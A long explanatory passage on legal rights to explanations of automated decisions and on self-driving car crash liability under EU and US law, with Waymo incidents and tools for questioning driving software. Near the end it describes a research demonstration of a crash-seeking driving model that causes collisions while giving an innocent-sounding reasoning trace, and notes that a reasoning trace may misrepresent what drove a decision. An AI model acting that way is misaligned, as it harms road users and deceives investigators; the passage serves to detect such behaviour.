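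The CJEU held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also could not excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of its system. The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest such decisions, and CK could hardly contest reasons she didn't understand.

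The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, which matters as much as plain language. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it didn't fit a refusal. The CJEU held that if the real credit check differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain how it reached the real result. A company can probably meet both requirements when a credit score uses a dozen factors. For a large neural network, an explanation that is both faithful and short may not exist, and the judgment offers no alternative for that case.

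The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The company can check this counterfactual by running the system again. But Bordt and colleagues found that many such statements can be true at once, and the judgment doesn't settle which ones CK should get.

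A company can no longer refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. If it wants to keep something secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled this incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure also lets the authority or court compare the company's explanation with the real formula.

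### Data protection after a crash

If the car's rear camera filmed the cyclist and she can be identified, she can ask the company for a copy of the footage. She could perhaps also ask for what the software recorded about her, such as the label it gave her and her distance from the car, because personal data can include data a company generates itself. This might not help her much. The footage of her shows how closely she was following, but the images that could explain why the car braked show a plastic sheet, and she has no data protection right to those.

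Getting an explanation of the braking itself would be harder. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The car's stop was automated, and a broken wrist is a significant effect. But the GDPR's introduction describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, and gives online credit applications and recruitment as examples. The car that braked for a plastic sheet hadn't evaluated anything about the cyclist. The rights that come with the explanation, such as asking for a human to step in, also make little sense for a stop that lasts two seconds.

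A pedestrian whom the car had detected and then hit would have a better argument. The GDPR defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate someone, and its examples include predicting a person's "behaviour, location or movements". Driving software that predicts where a pedestrian will walk comes very close to this definition. The company would reply that it did not know who she was and was predicting the path of a shape. No court appears to have ruled on this, and one might well conclude that legislators were concerned with decisions such as credit checks and did not mean to cover emergency braking.

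The right is much more likely to apply if software rejects the cyclist's insurance claim. In an earlier case, from 2023, the CJEU held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. By similar reasoning, an automated estimate of who was at fault might count as a decision if the insurer's staff relied heavily on it. The insurer would then have to explain the estimate, but not why the car braked.

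### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly as products, with the strictest rules for those it classes as high-risk. Article 86 also gives individuals a right to an explanation when a *deployer*, the organisation using the system, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

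In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call the right to an explanation under Article 86 the AI Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. It is somewhat broader than the GDPR right because it can apply when a person makes the final decision but relies mostly on the AI system. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge that the 2023 credit-score judgment removed much of the need for it.

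The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems for marking exams, selecting job applicants, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and ranking emergency calls. Driving a car isn't on the list. The nearest entry covers safety components in the management of critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act?* points out that Article 86 excludes that entry. A person injured at a junction therefore couldn't use the right to ask about an AI safety system that managed the traffic there.

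The Act leaves most of the regulation of AI in cars to vehicle approval law. Only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in motor vehicles, and Article 86 isn't one of them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, didn't change this. According to its introduction, the laws for such products will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Those articles cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, so legislators could carry out the plan in full without giving crash victims any right to an explanation. The cyclist would have no right under Article 86 to ask the car company why its car had braked, although she could ask the ambulance service how its AI system had ranked her emergency call.

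Even the ambulance service might argue that Article 86, the right to an explanation, doesn't bind it yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general start date in August 2026 didn't change. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so on paper the right already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in that chapter. Another article exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the chapter takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if it keeps its old system. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly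 to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so the GDPR comes first. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer federation BEUC calls for official guidelines that extend the CJEU's reasoning to Article 86. BEUC thinks an explanation should tell people enough to recognise whether somebody has broken the law. That would bring the explanation closer to a justification, because the reader could compare the decision with a rule. BEUC also wants deployers who refuse to explain a decision to give their reasons within a short deadline.

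### The new product liability rules

The EU law most likely to help someone hit by a self-driving car, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), contains no explicit right to an explanation. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The injured person doesn't need to have bought or used the product. Software counts as a product, and a company that builds cars for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the directive covers robotaxi companies.

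The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Self-driving cars already on the road by then start out under the old directive, but a later software update could bring them under the new one. Under the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris), a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied on the date of the modification. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't cover, and also creates or increases a hazard. Carmakers will presumably argue that their first risk assessments covered later updates, which would keep the cars under the old directive.

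The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearings. The company can ask for evidence too, such as a recording from the cyclist's helmet camera.

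This goes beyond ordinary disclosure in two ways. The court can require the company to present evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the recitals, the evidence can also include documents that the company creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A judge could therefore order a robotaxi company to turn its log into something like the NTSB's table for the Tempe crash. It is less clear whether she could order the company to rerun the drive without the plastic sheet, because a rerun produces new evidence instead of organising what exists.

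Unlike the CJEU's judgment, the Directive doesn't require the understandable version to describe what the system "actually applied". A company could therefore hand over its car's reasoning trace, which anyone can understand but which may have had little influence on the braking. A careful claimant would also ask for the raw data, so her own expert could check the understandable version against it.

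### When a court may presume a defect

The Directive also allows for cases in which the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the recitals, this includes a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires.
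- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical for such a defect.

A broader presumption was clearly written with AI in mind. It applies if the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, but proving it would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty. Another is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it or describe what makes the system hard to understand. The company may contest all of this and rebut any of the presumptions.

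Suppose the cyclist's crash happens in Ghent, Belgium, in late 2027, and the company put the car into service that spring. Her claim might go like this:

1. *She makes the claim plausible.* She produces her hospital records, a witness who saw nothing in the road except a plastic sheet, and recorder data showing that the car stopped hard from 25 miles an hour.
2. *The court orders disclosure.* She asks for the stored images, the log, the company's test reports and its records of similar stops. If the company has the images and doesn't produce them, the court presumes a defect, and the company has to rebut it.
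3. *The company produces everything, but the reason is missing.* The log shows a planned path that stops within 12 metres. Her expert can't tell whether the network responded to the sheet, the shadow under it or a sensor fault.
4. *She shows that a defect is likely.* The company's records list 45 hard stops for bags and sheets in the previous six months, and its own engineers had marked most of them as unnecessary. The court accepts that proving the defect inside the network would be excessively difficult, and presumes it.
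5. *The court presumes the causal link.* Needless hard stops typically lead to collisions from behind.
6. *The company tries to rebut the presumptions.* It might rerun the recording and show that its cameras could not have distinguished the sheet from a child at that distance, and that people are entitled to expect a car to stop in that situation.

If the company's rebuttal fails, it must compensate her for the injury to her wrist, and for the damage to her bicycle unless she used it only for work. It can't reduce the amount by blaming the builders who let the sheet blow away, because another party's conduct doesn't lower its liability to her. Her own conduct can reduce it, so the court may award her less if she was following too closely.

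The presumption allowed the court to decide the case even though nobody had established why the car braked. At the third step, the cyclist was stuck without an explanation. By the sixth, the presumption had shifted the need for one to the company, which had the network, the recordings and the engineers to look for it.

The company might instead argue that nobody could have known how the network would react to a plastic sheet. A manufacturer isn't liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The argument would be weak in Ghent, because the company had records of 45 earlier stops.

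The benefit to claimants depends largely on how courts interpret "likely". The recitals contrast it with the "high degree of probability" that national law often requires, so claimants in countries with that standard should benefit considerably. Where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, showing that a defect is likely may be hardly easier than proving it. Even there, claimants would benefit from being able to argue from the car's record without explaining how the network works.

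A court can't use a presumption to decide how safe a car must be. The 45 stops suggest a defect only if people are entitled to expect a car that doesn't brake like that. Suppose the company explained everything and said it had set its cars to brake for any child-sized shape because it would rather stop for 50 plastic sheets than hit one child. The court would then need no presumption about the facts, but it would still have to decide whether that was an acceptable way to design a car.

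### Discovery in the United States

If the crash happened in the United States, the cyclist's lawyers would rely on *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side can demand information from the other. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which most state rules resemble, allow requests for anything relevant and proportionate that isn't legally privileged. Her lawyers could demand documents and data from the company, and ask to test or sample them. They could send written questions, normally up to 25, which the company must answer under oath. They could also question its employees in person, as well as a witness the company must choose and prepare to speak for it.

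This can produce far more material than a European claimant should expect, because the EU rules are meant to prevent "non-specific searches". Internal emails and testimony can reveal who decided to release a version of the software and what they knew about it.

American claimants don't have a right to an account they can understand. The company may hand over documents as it usually keeps them. It must supply electronic data in a reasonably usable form, but that means usable by an expert. A claimant's lawyers can ask in writing why the car braked, and the company has to answer with the information available to it. "The network output a path that stopped the car" might be a truthful and complete answer. The rules don't generally require the company to run new tests to find a better one.

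A better answer may exist but remain secret. If the company's lawyers hire a consultant to rerun the drive and don't call that person as a witness, the other side can get the results only in exceptional circumstances. Judges can also order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn less than the cyclist does.

The US and the EU also treat missing evidence differently. If a company carelessly and permanently loses electronic data, a US federal judge can act to repair the harm to the other side. But unless the company meant to keep the data from the other side, the judge can't tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable. Such intent is hard to show, as the plaintiffs in the Benavides case found. The EU presumption doesn't depend on intent, but it applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a company could argue that this excludes data it deleted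 before anyone sued.

US law has no general presumption for cases that are too technical to prove. Many states let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which might help someone whose car drove into a wall on a clear day. Braking hard for something that really was in the road is less obviously a malfunction. The cyclist would probably need an expert to explain terabytes of disclosed data to the jury.

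## Judging the driving instead of the network

The cyclist could avoid much of that expense if the court asked whether a careful person would have stopped there, rather than why the network stopped the car. A witness can testify that the thing in the road was obviously a sheet of plastic, and jurors who drive can decide whether it justified braking that hard with a bicycle close behind.

### The computer driver

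In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, propose writing this idea into legislation. The law would create a "computer driver", a legal fiction that lets a court treat driving software as a person with a driver's duties. The computer driver would be negligent whenever it drove with less care than a court expects of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay the damages.

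Koopman argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability shouldn't be the only remedy for the everyday mishaps that computer drivers will have. The proposal would make small claims cheaper, because claimants would seldom need experts on the software's design.

A particular driver's abilities already matter little in negligence law. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, although she couldn't have met it. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't excuse its computer driver by pointing to the limits of its cameras. In the imagined lawsuit in Ghent, the company tried to rebut the presumption of a defect by showing that its cameras could not have distinguished the sheet from a child. Under Widen and Koopman's rule, that argument would fail if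 an attentive person could have told the difference.

Applying the rule is harder when a person and a computer share the driving. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman distinguish four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and add rules for the handover between them. Under their proposal, a court couldn't blame the human for failing to prevent a crash for a set time after the computer hands over control. Otherwise, companies might escape liability by blaming whoever was in the driver's seat.

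Britain has put a similar standard into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles for assessing self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), they are mainly meant to guide the minister who decides whether to authorise a vehicle. The Act's standard therefore applies mainly to a type of vehicle before it goes on the road, whereas Widen and Koopman's applies to one piece of driving after a crash. The principles were still a draft in June 2026. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government planned to have the necessary secondary legislation ready by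 the second half of 2027.

### Are people any easier to explain?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues defended a similar position in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argued that critics hold software to a double standard. Nobody can inspect a person's reasoning directly, and people often describe it inaccurately, yet courts and employers accept explanations based on what the person believed and wanted. They thought software should meet the same standard, which doesn't usually require an account of inner workings.

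Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh later replied, partly with automated transport in mind, that a double standard is sometimes right. One reason to agree with them is that thousands of cars run the same software, so if one car mistakes a windblown plastic sheet for a child, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake. A human driver's mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to repeat it.

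People are also easier to predict than networks. A judge can assume that someone who brakes for a plastic sheet will probably brake for a large cardboard box, because she has a similar mind. A network might brake for the sheet and drive into the box. So if we say that the car "believed" there was a child in the road, we can predict much less about its future behaviour than if we said the same of a person.

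Both replies concern future crashes. They don't show that the cyclist needs an explanation to win compensation for a crash that has already happened, so Zerilli's argument still supports a rule like Widen and Koopman's. The argument gives much weaker support to a regulator who has to decide whether the cars may keep driving.

### Putting a careful driver in the car's place

Jurors can imagine meeting a plastic sheet, but few could say whether anyone would have stopped in time for a child who appeared one second before the impact. Engineers can estimate this with a simulation:

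1. They reconstruct the crash from logs and video.
2. They identify the moment when an attentive driver could first have noticed the danger.
3. They replace the car's response with that of a model driver, who continues at the same speed for a short reaction time and then brakes.
4. They check whether the model driver hits the person and, if so, how fast.

In the simplest version, the impact speed is

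*v = √(v₀² − 2a(D − v₀t))*

where *v₀* is the speed before braking, *D* is the distance to the person when she appears, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the deceleration. If the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second. UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rules, includes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes one of them as taking 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then braking at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. This driver would travel 8.7 metres before braking, have only 1.3 metres left to slow down, and hit the child at 14 mph. A computer driver that reacted 0.3 seconds sooner would hit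 her at 4 mph.

That calculation assumes the car brakes fully at once. The regulation's model takes 0.6 seconds to build up to full braking, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation with that delay.

| Driver | Speed before braking | Reaction time | Impact with instant full braking | Impact with gradual braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 17 mph | 0.85 s | 4 mph | 13 mph |
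| Model human | 17 mph | 1.15 s | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| Model human | 15 mph | 1.15 s | 7 mph | 13 mph |
| Model human | 12 mph | 1.15 s | None, stops 1.9 m short | None, stops 0.4 m short |

One assumption about the brakes reduces the computer's advantage from about 10 mph to about 3. The speed before braking matters even more. A person who had slowed to 12 mph in case a child stepped out would not have hit her, despite reacting more slowly than the computer.

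The choice of model driver also affects the result. Olleja and colleagues tested both of the regulation's model drivers on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the human driver had avoided a collision. The model used above braked later than the human in 27 cases and crashed in three of those. In another four it didn't respond. The other model braked earlier than the human in 28 cases and never crashed. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first didn't behave like a competent and careful driver and that the second seemed overly careful. The same car could therefore look better or worse than a careful human, depending on which model an expert used. A company could choose the model that favored its car, much as it could choose among heat maps.

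### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

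The post doesn't name the model or show the calculation. Waymo presumably used NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which its own staff developed. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that the model reacts quickly to a sudden danger and more slowly to one that develops gradually. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested it on 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided 12 of the collisions and NIEON avoided 10. A technical paper by Scanlon and colleagues with the same title was due for publication in April 2026, more than two months after Waymo's claim about peer review. Waymo may therefore have been referring to an earlier paper on part of the model.

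In some ways NIEON is a demanding standard. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver is always attentive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model simulates braking alone and swerving to either side, then uses whichever worked best. A real driver has to choose before knowing the outcome. But Waymo also adjusts the model's reaction time, and sets a stricter one for tests involving pedestrians and cyclists. That's reasonable in an engineering test, but in a lawsuit it would mean that one side had chosen how quickly the hypothetical human reacts. In the worked example, 0.3 seconds made most of the difference.

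The model also starts at whatever speed Waymo's car was travelling. Scanlon and colleagues say they did this to test reactions separately from the driving that leads up to a conflict. So the 14 mph figure estimates what an attentive person would have done if they had also been driving past that line of cars at 17 mph. It doesn't show whether a careful person would have been going that fast.

The federal regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only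 about 40 feet earlier. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was within the limit, but drivers are often expected to go slower than that when children are about. If a jury thought a careful driver would have slowed to 12 mph, Waymo's faster reaction would be a poor defence.

*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of simulated testing in general, finding that it concentrates on avoiding collisions and lacks a comprehensive way to assess how well a car drives. Waymo's collision tests, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, also leave out the risk that a car's emergency stop will cause someone else to run into it, which is how the cyclist broke her wrist.

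### Making the case before the crash

Comparing the car with a human driver also reveals little about how responsibly the company behaved. Two companies' cars might stop for the same plastic sheet in the same way, even though one company tested its software thoroughly and missed the problem while the other knew about it and released the software anyway. Widen and Koopman's rule would treat both as negligent drivers, but a court considering punitive damages would want to distinguish between them. In the Tempe crash, the decision to delay braking for a second was open to criticism whether or not a human could have stopped in time.

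A *safety case* can help to distinguish them. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the company writes before deployment to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the braking car, the company might argue that unnecessary hard stops are rare enough to be acceptable, and support this with test results, an estimate of how often people get hit from behind, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A judge could compare those reasons with what the company knew. The cyclist's lawyer could also ask why, if the safety case didn't mention unnecessary braking.

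New UN rules require such a document. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that also produced Regulation 157, adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also reports the vote and calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules consist of a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can put into their own law.

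As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to:

- run a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- write a safety case demonstrating that the system can safely perform the whole driving task;
- monitor the vehicles after deployment and report on their safety.

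The date the approval regulation takes effect is less certain than the date of the vote. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. That would be unusually fast, since Regulation 157 passed in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. With a similar interval, the new regulation would take effect in January 2027.

The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomes the rules but regards them as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". A safety case is still the company's own argument, and it justifies releasing a system, not every later decision. It can't establish on its own whether the collision with the cyclist came from one of the rare stops that the company had predicted and accepted, or from a cause that nobody had considered.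 The UN rules also require monitoring, partly because repeated incidents can show that the original argument was wrong.

### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding what a careful driver would do. NHTSA opened the investigation described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus.

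Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes the cause its engineers found. The software had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus, and drove on. This explanation is easy to understand, but it does not justify the behaviour, because a driver who thinks they are blocking a school bus still has to wait for the children.

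Waymo installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district complained in a letter to NHTSA that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the new software, since installation continued until 17 November.

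According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo car therefore did no worse than most of the drivers around it, but clearly worse than a careful driver would have.

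A court judging the driving would see the same violation as before, but an engineer would see a different problem, because the earlier explanation doesn't cover a wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan. The prediction fault and the workers' wrong answers would need separate fixes, for example changing the predictions and retraining the workers.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Koopman had already written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not completely solved the problem. The later violations support him, but they don't show that the fix had no effect, because the faulty release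 had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's investigation continued for nearly a year afterwards. NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period to tell whether violations became less frequent. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

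NHTSA could identify the violations without an explanation of the software, but in its new inquiry the agency is also looking for the causes of the later incidents. It needs to know those causes to judge whether another update will prevent more incidents.

### Why a good record doesn't settle one case

A company whose cars crash less often than human drivers has a strong argument for keeping them on the road. But a human driver with a spotless record is still liable for running a red light, and the same should apply to a computer driver. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and robotaxis injure 20. Some of those 20, like the cyclist, may be people whom a human driver would not have hurt.

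Koopman and Widen therefore treat lower overall risk as only one of several requirements for automated vehicles. They also want companies to avoid negligent driving and to limit any shift of risk onto vulnerable groups. A fleet could reduce total injuries by protecting its passengers very well while hitting more cyclists. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

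Statistics are more useful for defending a general policy. If the company has set its cars to brake for any child-sized shape, it can try to show that this policy prevents more injuries than it causes. To use that defence against the cyclist, it would also have to explain why the car braked, to show that her crash resulted from the policy and not from a shadow or a sensor fault.

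## What-if questions and written driving rules

To find out whether the car followed its policy on child-sized shapes or responded to a shadow, an engineer can remove the shadow from the recording and run the software again. The result is a counterfactual, a statement of what the car would have done without the shadow. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving people such statements instead of describing how a system works. In the paper's example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. She can use this without understanding the bank's model, and the bank doesn't have to show it to her.

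### The smallest change that alters the outcome

Many different changes might have got her the loan, so Wachter and colleagues look for a small one. Let *x* be the real input, *f(x)* the system's output, and *y′* the output the person wanted. A program searches for an altered input *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first part grows as the output moves away from the desired output *y′*, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. For *d*, the paper suggests dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most factors unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

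The researchers tried the search on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. With a cruder distance measure, the search produced impossible values. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it gave one student a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. Adjusting the distance for how much each factor varies brought the grades back into a normal range.

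For black students, these solutions always changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a solution that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because another solution might change it. Similarly, it may be true both that the car would have driven on without the plastic sheet and that it would have driven on without the shadow.

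Impossible solutions are a bigger problem with photographs. The smallest change that makes an image network give a different answer is often a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, which no person would notice. "The car would have driven on if these pixels had been one per cent darker" might be true, but no street would produce that image. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered input must be possible as well as close to the original, and that researchers needed better ways to describe what real images look like before the method could be relied on for images. Image-editing models have since made it much easier to erase a whole object convincingly, but a person then chooses the change, instead of the program searching for the smallest one.

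### Questioning a driving program

A lawyer usually has a particular change in mind anyway. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called *soid* for asking about it. An investigator puts questions to the program that made the car's decisions, and gets a mathematical proof with each answer. It works like this:

1. The investigator picks a critical moment from the car's log. The tool turns the log entries into equations, such as "other car's position = 1.376" and "other car's signal = right".
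2. The investigator chooses which facts to change, and what behaviour to ask about.
3. The tool runs the decision program with symbols in place of the facts that the investigator wants to vary. Wherever the program contains an "if", the tool follows every branch that could apply and records the condition for taking it. This is called *symbolic execution*, and it produces a logical formula, *Π*, that describes everything the program could do in the situations the investigator has chosen.
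4. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a formula can be true, finds the answer.
5. The investigator uses the answer to decide what to ask next.

The questions come in three forms. A *did* question concerns what actually happened. A *might* question asks if there is at least one changed situation in which the car would have behaved in a certain way, and a *would* question asks if it would have done so in all of them. If *φ* describes the changed situations and *β* the behaviour, the solver has to establish one of these:

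*might: φ, Π and β are all true for at least one set of values*

*would: whenever φ and Π are true, β is true*

To answer a "would" question, the solver looks for an exception. If it finds one, the investigator can see it. If none exists, the solver has proved the answer for every situation that *φ* covers, and there may be billions.

This could help the cyclist if the car's planner was a program with named inputs. Her expert could ask whether the car would have braked at full force for anything labelled "pedestrian", however close the vehicle behind was. A yes would prove that traffic behind the car didn't affect how the planner braked for pedestrians, whereas rerunning the drive a thousand times could only suggest it.

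### Three cars at a junction

Judson and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a simulated crash. A self-driving car is at a junction and doesn't have the right of way. It detects that a car coming from the side has its right turn signal on, and moves off. The other car goes straight ahead, and they collide. Three very different cars could have done this:

- *A reasonable car* moved off because the signal suggested that the other car would turn.
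- *An impatient car* would have moved off whatever the risk.
- *A crash-seeking car* looks for collisions that it can cause without an obvious traffic violation, perhaps for insurance fraud, and drives on if there is no opportunity.

Reasoning traces from the reasonable car and the crash-seeking one could even contain the same innocent-sounding explanation, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

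Two questions distinguish the three cars. First, might the car have stayed where it was if the other car had signalled differently? Second, would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn? For the reasonable car, the answer should be yes to the first question and no to the second. For the impatient car, it should be no to both. For the crash-seeking car, it should be no to the first and yes to the second, because the car would wait to lure the other car into passing in front of it.

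The researchers trained three versions of a simple driving model by rewarding them differently. The crash-seeking version, for example, earned 500 points for a collision and 50 for finishing its journey. They then put questions to all three on a single workstation:

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move off? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 seconds |
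| Might it have stayed put, given some other signal? | Yes | No | No | About 8 seconds |
| Might it have stayed put, given any signal and a range of positions for the other car? | Yes | No | Yes | 2 to 5 minutes |

The bottom row covers more situations than the question about arriving first. It includes other signals that would have made the reasonable car wait, so that car's answer is yes. The three columns still differ, so an investigator could tell the cars apart. Adding a third car that didn't affect the decision roughly doubled the time for the question about signals, to around 16 seconds. Allowing a range of positions made the tool much slower because it had to follow 19 paths through the program instead of three.

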